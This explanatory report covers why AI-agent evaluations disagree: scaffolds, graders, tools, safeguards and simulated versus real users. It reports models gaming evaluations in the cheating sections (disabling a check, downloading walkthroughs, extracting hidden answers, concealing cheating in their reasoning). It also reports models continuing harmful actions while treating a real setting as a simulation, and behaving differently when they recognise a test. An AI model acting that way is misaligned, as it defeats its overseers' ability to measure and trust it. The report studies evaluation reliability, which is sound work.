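### How large scaffold effects usually are

Starace's study of June 2026 is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of its questions, with three attempts at each, and published the hypotheses in advance. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model took turns as planner, actor and rater, and in the third it wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

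The biggest effect was a gap of 28 percentage points on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with a planner, actor and rater. That figure leaves out many Claude runs that broke down after Anthropic's service returned an error code that the surrounding software didn't recognise. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, because the ReAct loop had a web browser instead of web search and had no text editor.

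The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they make a better comparison. With broken runs counted as failures, Opus 4.7 scored 70% with a planner, actor and rater and 66% with the complete plan. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 43% and 23%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the complete plan, scoring 86% compared with 75%. Whether a more elaborate scaffold raises or lowers scores therefore depends on the model.

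Changing the scaffold barely changes some systems' scores. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored above 95% in all three, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help. Kimi K3's token use varied more than its accuracy, from 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold to 2.6 million in another. Two testers might therefore agree on how well an agent works but disagree on whether it is worth the money.

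A developer's scaffold usually gives its model a modest advantage. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from an earlier version of the same coding benchmark, on which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that companies' published scores for Claude and Gemini models are usually 2 to 4 points above the best results from open-source scaffolds. The scaffold is enough to explain a gap of that size between a developer's report and an outsider's. It might also explain a gap of 40 points, as with GPT-5.4, but that explanation should be supported by evidence from the logs.

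### Ranking systems and ranking models

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far a ranking would hold up if somebody repeated the evaluation under new conditions. Their October 2026 study covers 22 benchmarks, including the nine on the Princeton leaderboard. Their measure is a coefficient between 0 and 1:

reliability = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

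The signal is the differences the evaluation is meant to measure, and the noise is everything else that can change the ranking. If the coefficient is 1, the ranking would come out the same every time, and if it is 0, the ranking is pure chance. The square root of the coefficient is the correlation between the scores the testers observed and the scores an unlimited evaluation would produce.

On the nine Princeton benchmarks, the coefficient for fixed pairs of model and scaffold was between 0.94 and 0.99, which means a correlation of at least 0.97. In the same data, the coefficient for the models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, or a correlation between 0.38 and 0.92. If a model does well only in Claude Code, that counts as signal for a customer choosing a complete product but as noise for somebody who wants to know which model is better in general.

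More tasks don't solve the problem. Let M be the variance between models and F the variance that comes from how well particular models fit particular scaffolds. With an unlimited number of tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

M / (M + F/s)

If M and F are equal, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5 for a test with one scaffold, but it could reach 0.8 with four. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimate that using infinitely many tasks would raise the coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153.

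Of the nine benchmarks, the hard version of CORE-Bench had the highest agreement between scaffolds on the order of the models, at 0.852. This is probably because its models' scores range from about 4% to 78%, so the weak ones stay near the bottom in any scaffold. A scaffold can change a score drastically without changing the order much. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Most benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so all of these estimates are rough.

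If two testers ran the same model in the same scaffold and still ranked it very differently against its competitors, the cause is probably the grading, the users or one of the settings below.

### Tools, budgets and tries

Extra tools usually raise a score, sometimes for the wrong reason. A coding agent with internet access can download missing software, but it can also look up the published solution. Before Dan and colleagues closed off the network, one leading model had copied solutions word for word from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. So when a trial with an open network has a better result than one without, copying may explain part of the difference.

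Faulty tools have the opposite effect. In the same study, two of the scaffolds gave agents a different version of a program from the one the grader used, which caused 13 attempts to fail. Small faults like this are more likely when an outside tester has to assemble a setup that the developer has used for months.

A bigger token or time budget also raises scores, up to a point. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test were still rising at 100 million tokens, while giving Claude Code extra tokens made almost no difference in METR's test. A reader can tell whether the limit mattered by checking how many runs reached it and how those runs ended. In the SWE-Bench Pro study, 78 runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash used up their 50 minutes, but 65 of them still passed with the work they had finished. On CORE-Bench v1.1, timeouts caused 17 of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues examined,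 so a longer limit might have helped.

More tries can raise an agent's score if one success is enough, or lower it if every attempt has to work. Extra tries are easy to miss when they happen inside a developer's scaffold, which may produce several candidate solutions and submit the most promising one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists this among the reasons for companies' higher scores. Scores also depend on which failed runs testers repeat. In their comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues gave an agent a second attempt if it ran out of time without a passing solution, which raises scores slightly. Starace repeated runs that had crashed but never runs that gave wrong answers.

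When an agent tries each task only once, luck alone can produce a noticeable gap in scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.733 on 15 customer-service tasks, then 0.867 when the test was repeated with exactly the same setup. Changing the scaffold moved the model's score by up to 0.2, not much more than the difference between those two identical runs. Nearly every entry on Princeton's CORE-Bench leaderboard comes from a single run. A 36-point difference is too large for this to matter, but the 9-point reversal for Opus 4.1 is less certain.

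Sometimes one tester changes several of these things at once. The research group Epoch AI runs a well-known coding benchmark on new models, and in February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, scores improved significantly when the group retested key models. Its default chart now leaves out the older results. The tester and benchmark kept the same names, so someone comparing a score from before the upgrade with one from after it could mistake some of the upgrade's effect for progress in the models.

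### Safeguards

Developers often switch off a model's protections against misuse when measuring what it can do. This raises the success rate on restricted tasks and the rate of harmful behaviour. Outsiders who test the public product usually have the protections on, so they may find the agent less capable and better behaved than the developer does.

Filters can make two trials of the same model impossible to compare. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers cybersecurity tests that the company ran, as is standard, without the filters that accompany its released models. When Anthropic later ran records of three incidents from those tests through the filters for Claude Fable 5, the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, because the instructions themselves described an attack. A customer who gave the public product the same task would have learned almost nothing about the model's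 skill or judgement.

"Safeguards on" can also mean very different things. Claude Code's automatic mode has a separate filter that checks actions one at a time. Anthropic estimates that this filter would have blocked 66% of one model's actions in these tests and only 7% of another's. Filters can also interrupt harmless work. In Starace's study, two ordinary GAIA questions triggered a provider's content filter, which ended 28 runs and slightly lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

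### Whether the agent takes the setting for real

A simulated environment is usually easier for an agent than a real one. Real websites change, block automated visitors and lose files, as the Princeton team found when one paper's data disappeared. Developers who test an agent in a simulation will therefore tend to get higher success rates than outsiders who test it on live systems. The agent's safety is harder to predict, because its behavior may depend on whether its actions appear to have consequences.

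Anthropic's assessment describes four incidents in which the model was given a wrong description of its environment. An outside partner had built the cybersecurity tests, and the instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it was connected to the open internet and could reach other organisations' systems. Nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 records, missed some of the affected tests, and the company found the fourth incident only while collecting records for METR. A developer acting in good faith can therefore still describe the test environment incorrectly in its report.

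The models reacted to the mismatch differently. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but by September it thought this conclusion had relied too much on what the models said about themselves. When it restarted Mythos 5 partway through the test with clearer signs that the situation was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

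Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation to see how often its models would do something seriously harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had in some way described the setting as fake, which this time it was. The percentages may therefore overstate how often the models would cause harm if they knew the systems and people were real. Anthropic also points out that the program running the tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

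A model that recognises a safety test may also behave better than it would at work, which biases the result in the opposite direction. Anthropic raises this possibility too, so a reader can't adjust every simulated result in the same direction. It helps to know what the agent was told about its surroundings, what it could actually reach, and whether its logs contain remarks about being in a test. If one trial's logs contain many such remarks and the other's contain none, the agents may have been responding to different situations even if every setting matched.

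## Checking how success was graded

Two testers can report very different success rates for the same agent doing the same work because they count different things as success. METR (2026) found an extreme case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Like GPT-5.4 before it, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, and on that basis it estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours. The estimate from the same runs rose to 71 hours when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

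A company that wants honest work would count a stolen answer as a failure. But a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without it, so 11.3 hours may be too low. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Testers can also differ in what they count as a pass, not just in how they count cheating. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) regraded saved outputs under different rules. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, the same outputs had a success rate of 34.2% or 13.3%, depending on the definition of a pass. The paper also examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents, and found that none reported, alongside the headline score, how many runs had failed, crashed or dropped out.

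### Graders that reject good work

*Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) tested an agent on 153 data-analysis questions, each with a single number as the answer. A person who read the full transcripts found 72 correct answers. An automatic grader that took the last number in the output as the answer found only 19, because the agent tended to finish with numbered suggestions for next steps. A better method of locating the answer found 62, and a grader built on a language model found 70. The measured success rate was therefore 12%, 41% or 46%, depending on the automatic grader, while the true rate was 47%. None of the graders accepted a wrong answer.

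Strict grading also affects agents that operate websites and desktop software. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 10.7% of them, the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected it. Another 4.7% were attempts at tasks that nobody could have completed, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Wrong rejections varied widely by benchmark, with five in 23 runs on WebArena and none in 24 on WorkArena. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how many recorded successes were wrong.

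An attempt can be recorded as a failure because the grader never ran. On Princeton's leaderboard, a general-purpose scaffold trailed one written for an airline customer-service benchmark by 13 points. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grading, although it looked like a scaffold effect of the kind seen on CORE-Bench. The benchmark grades an attempt only after the conversation has formally ended, and the general scaffold often stopped without triggering that ending. The grader ran on 51% of the general scaffold's attempts, compared with 98% for the specialised one, and the leaderboard stored ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu graded every attempt, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning, but the old scores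 remain.

### Graders that accept bad work

A grader that trusts the agent's own report can easily be too lenient. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a test in which a grader read only the agent's account of its coding work, not the code itself, and gave every model a score between 0.90 and 1.00. The models were still ranked in the right order, so someone who looked only at the ranking would have missed the leniency.

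*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, from September 2026, describes a more elaborate version of the same mistake. In its benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent must download trade records from a mock data service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates, clean them up, and submit them with a log of the work. Agents built on two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

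The benchmark had two faults. The scaffold did the hard parts, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates, so the model had little left to do. The judge also never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It checked, for example, whether the number of records matched the number the agent had stated. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. Correct records lost about 0.4 when the log contradicted them.

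The researchers then repaired both faults. They left the work to the models and scored the records with a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of submitted records that are correct, and R is the share of true records that the agent submitted. An agent can't score well by submitting only a few records that are likely to be correct, or by submitting everything it finds. The table shows four of the seven models in the comparison.

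| Model | Scaffold does the work, original judge | Scaffold does the work, F1 | Model does the work, original judge | Model does the work, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

With the original scaffold, all the models submitted identical data, so even a perfect grader couldn't have told them apart. Once the models did the work, the original judge was too lenient with some submissions and too strict with others. It gave Llama more than half marks for submissions with no correct records, and took almost a quarter off GPT-5's score although its records were perfect.

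The researchers built ComtradeBench themselves, and it covers only one narrow kind of work. They also gave corrupted answers to the graders of two widely used benchmarks, τ-bench and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, and both graders rejected the answers. Graders as poor as ComtradeBench's may therefore be uncommon, but confirming this would require testing each one.

### Agents that cheat

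A weak grader does more damage when the agent finds the weakness. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as an AI model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. Hamin and Edelman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI searched its old test logs for cheating in late 2025.

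CAISI found two forms of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets an answer it shouldn't have. GPT-5, for instance, downloaded walkthroughs of the hacking challenges it was supposed to solve. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. When CAISI asked OpenAI's o4-mini to fix a bug that set off a check in the code, the model disabled the check instead. GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server through a particular security flaw, but it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

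Models cheated successfully in about 0.3% of runs on two of the benchmarks, but in 4.8% on a third, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. These are minimum figures, because the search tool may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, models often tried to guess the secret string that proves they solved a hacking challenge, but never succeeded.

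In the *Background* to these findings, CAISI judges cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood. A model can therefore cheat by breaking an unwritten rule, and two testers with different rules can disagree in good faith about the same run. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published logs that they ran SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, without internet access, while CAISI had been allowing it. The benchmark's documentation didn't make clear whether to allow access. If one tester accepts solutions copied from the web and another blocks the web, a model that follows the spirit of the task will look worse relative to its competitors in the first tester's trial than in the second's.

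The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat at least some of the time. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than others. When asked about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their written reasoning. AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. A trial report that mentions no such review may include successes that came from cheating.

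### When passing the test isn't what the user needs

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent succeeds if its change to the code passes a set of automatic tests. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

In March 2026, METR published a study of how much this matters. METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

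The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. Reviewers differ in taste, so even code that was once good enough won't always get through again. To avoid blaming the AI models for this, METR divided their acceptance rates by the human one:

adjusted acceptance rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The automatic tests passed all the human-written changes, so scores from those tests needed no adjustment.

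Even after the adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests. A developer who grades by the tests could therefore report a 60% success rate when maintainers would accept 36% of the same changes.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which means the tests were too lenient. Others worked but were badly written, which the tests weren't designed to detect. Bad style matters to a maintainer who has to work with the code for years, though a user who only needs a working script could reasonably ignore it.

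The models had one attempt each and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems, and it doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be different for current ones. The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

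SWE-bench Verified can also be too strict. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests as the first of two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three.

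OpenAI's second reason is that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model might therefore score higher because it has memorized more of the benchmark.

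METR and OpenAI found opposite faults in the same tests partly because METR mostly examined changes that had passed, while OpenAI examined problems on which its model had often failed. METR also had maintainers review a few failed changes, covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one. OpenAI's much higher figure doesn't contradict this, because it comes from unusually hard problems and counts flawed tasks rather than wrongly rejected solutions. An agent's solution can still be bad when the task has a flawed test.

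OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others let incomplete ones pass. The company withdrew its recommendation.

### A short procedure

A reader with two conflicting reports should first check how each one defined success. That includes what the grader examined (the agent's own account, the output or the final state of the system) and how the testers handled runs that crashed, runs in which the agent cheated and runs that never reached the grader. If one report measures success by passing tests and the other by customer acceptance, both may be accurate.

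The next step is to read a sample of the logs, with successes and failures in separate piles. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show why both are needed. On the airline benchmark, faulty and ambiguous tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often leading agents succeed on all five attempts at a task. The headline scores also hid failures that would probably be catastrophic in real use. If s is the reported success rate, a the share of successes that turn out to be wrong and b the share of failures that turn out to be wrong, then

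corrected success rate = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

If a developer reports an 80% success rate and the reader finds that a quarter of the successes and a tenth of the failures were misgraded, the corrected rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 62%. As the reported rate rises, wrongly accepted work affects the correction more and wrongly rejected work affects it less.

Small samples leave a lot of room for error. If a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen successes and finds nothing wrong, they can only conclude, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than a tenth of all successes are wrong. Rare cheating is even harder to catch. If it occurs in 0.3% of runs, a sample of 30 has about a 9% chance of including a case. For this reason, CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends using AI tools to search all the logs and having people check what the tools find.

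Finally, the reader should look for a trivial baseline, such as the score of a simple script, an empty submission or an agent that does nothing. In the airline benchmark that Liu examined, some tasks only require looking things up, and an agent passes the database check on those if it leaves the database unchanged. If the baseline comes close to the agent's score, as the script did on ComtradeBench, even a high score is very weak evidence of the model's ability.

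## Comparing the people who used the agent

If two testers ran the same system and graded it in the same way, the next thing to compare is who used it. A change of users can multiply an agent's failure rate without any change to the agent. The rate is a weighted average:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all groups of users, of (the group's share of dealings × the group's failure rate)

As an invented example, suppose an agent fails in 1% of interactions with cooperative users and 40% of those with probing users, who make odd requests to see what happens. In an office where probing users account for 5% of interactions, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%. In a newsroom where they account for 60%, it is 0.40 × 1% + 0.60 × 40%, or 24.4%. The newsroom would report more than eight times the office's failure rate for the same agent.

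The shares refer to dealings, not people. If 5% of the office staff are probing users but each of them talks to the agent ten times as often as a cooperative colleague, they account for about 34% of dealings, and the overall rate rises to about 14%. The formula also assumes that users' dealings don't affect each other. In a shop with shared prices, one user who talks the agent into charging nothing spoils every later sale, including those to polite customers.

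Failure rates can differ between groups even when nobody is probing the agent. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked people in four countries to play customers of an online shop where an agent built on GPT-4o handled orders and returns. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Two testers who recruited from different communities could therefore report success rates about 11 percentage points apart.

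### How groups of users differ

Experienced users of a tool know how much detail to give it and when to start again. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude are substantially more successful with it than newcomers. A developer's employees are usually experienced, so an in-house trial will tend to show better results than a customer's first week of use. Some of the difference between experienced users and newcomers may come from selection, because people who get poor results from a tool often stop using it.

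Users' knowledge of the subject can make an agent look more or less useful. Experts are more likely to notice a wrong answer, but they also have less to gain from a right one. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study of customer-support staff in which AI raised productivity by 14 to 15% on average and by 34% among novices. In a trial with only novices, the same tool would have looked more than twice as useful.

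Users loyal to an agent's maker may forgive mistakes that a stranger would report. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, had language models play the users and told some of them to favor a particular agent, excuse its errors and accept imperfect work. This changed the agents' scores and ranking. Few real employees would be so partial, and working for the maker doesn't always make people gentle. Anthropic's staff, for example, set out to make their shopkeeper agent misbehave.

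Novelty also affects the results, since even those employees eventually tired of their pranks. If probing fell from 30% to 5% of dealings in the invented office over a few months, the failure rate would drop from 12.7% to 2.95%, and the developer might credit its latest upgrade. Failures could also go unnoticed if users who checked every answer in the first week grow bored and later approve answers without reading them. There is little direct evidence on the size of either effect.

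It also matters whether users lose anything when the agent makes a mistake. A reporter who receives a free PlayStation has a reason to keep going, whereas customers spending their own money have reason to check the order. In most studies the participants are playing a role, so they lose nothing if the agent makes a mistake. Real stakes might make them more careful, but could also make them hurried or upset, and then they might explain their problem less clearly.

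### Medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a model's ability carries over when people use it. They tested chatbots, which answered questions but, unlike agents, didn't take actions on anyone's behalf. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

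The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full text of a scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the people using them, who did about as well as the control group.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, users left important details out of their first message, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the chatbots named a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73% of cases, so many users saw a correct suggestion and left it out of their answer. About a third of the chatbots' suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions users finally listed, so users were only slightly better than chance at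 picking out the correct suggestions.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This rule favors answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. Even so, a developer testing a model on complete case descriptions and a clinic watching patients use it could truthfully report success rates of 95% and about a third, respectively.

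Users with more expertise wouldn't necessarily close the gap. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in the autumn of 2024, and current models know far more medicine. It is less clear whether patients now benefit more from using them. One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of a health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The product's advice shifted in borderline cases, mostly toward less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down the patient's symptoms.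 The test used written cases instead of live patients, but it suggests that how people describe a problem still affects the advice they get.

### Coding tools and the developers who tried them

Studies of AI coding tools have reported everything from large gains to a slowdown, partly because they tested different developers on different work. In 2023, Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, tested GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. The task, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), was to write a web server in JavaScript, and developers with Copilot finished 55.8% faster than those without it. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that less experienced developers gained more. It also describes later trials with 4,867 developers at three companies, where the average gain was 26% but senior developers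 who knew their company's code gained little or nothing.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR deliberately recruited developers who knew their code. The 16 developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

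These results are compatible because a maintainer already knows how to make most changes and has higher standards for the code than a developer who only needs a small web server to work. But the tools also differed, so we can't attribute the gap between the studies to the developers alone.

| Trial | Developers | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot experiment, 2023 | Programmers of varying experience | One set task | Finished 55.8% faster |
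| Trials at three companies | 4,867 employees | Their normal work | 26% more output on average |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced maintainers | 246 tasks on their own projects | Took 19% longer |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | 10 of the original 16 | Tasks on their own projects | Took 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | 47 from a wider range of projects | Tasks on their own projects | Took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |

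The last two rows come from a follow-up that Becker, Rush and colleagues consider unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). Both confidence intervals, shown in brackets, include no effect. By then, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

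The people and tasks with the most to gain made up a smaller share of the trial than they do in real life, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for this and got a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favor a high figure. The original trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

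The 19% slowdown reflects early-2025 tools. More recent evidence suggests that AI speeds up coding, but estimates of the benefit depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they measure. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed.

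Company records also show larger gains in coding than in finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding agents raised productivity but created a bottleneck, because colleagues needed longer to review the code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which coding activity rose by up to 180% but software releases rose by only 30%. A programmer and the head of a software company could therefore give very different accounts of the same tool.

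### Simulated users

Tests in which a language model plays the customer are cheap and easy to repeat, but simulated customers are often easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 airline and retail tasks to 451 people and 31 language models, who played customers of an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its best result was 77.8%.

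The transcripts suggest why. Real customers wrote short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for customers simulated by GPT-4o, which were polite about three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and to try another approach when something went wrong, while real customers were more likely to complain. The agent therefore got less practice with simulated customers at drawing out information or calming people down.

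A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulators trained on real users' conversations. Assistants looked substantially worse with these simulators, and the paper takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators had been hiding weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues included a simulator of this kind, and the agent did worse with it than with people. However, they attribute this to the simulator's limited ability to follow complicated role instructions.

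The choice of model for the simulated user can affect an agent's score as much as a change of scaffold. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with seven simulated users. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and its score on airline tasks ranged from 64% to 92%, though luck explains some of the airline range because there were only 50 tasks, each run once. The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed while doing less of the work the test was supposed to measure.

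Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. When Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent had failed all five times with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some improvement was likely anyway, since the agent had probably failed a few of those tasks by bad luck. But on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed the failure mainly to the user in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. A developer who relied on simulation might spend time correcting the agent's actions when customers needed it to ask clearer questions.

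A simulated user can sound human and still approve broken work. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four judges compared real and simulated users of coding agents and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users to test whether four existing sets of checks would detect them. The best set detected six. None detected the users who favored one agent, and some of the combined scores were higher for users instructed to accept broken work.

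Despite these faults, simulation can help a developer choose between versions of an agent. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real customers of the Brazilian bank Nubank across four versions of its card-delivery agent. The simulated customers wrote much more, with only 22% using 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Yet the same versions scored best and worst with both groups, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74. Four versions are too few for that correlation to mean much, and two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. A later test provides stronger evidence. Nubank used simulation to pick a new model for the agent that replaced this one, then tested it on real customers, and the share who finished without asking for human help rose by 8.8 percentage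 points.

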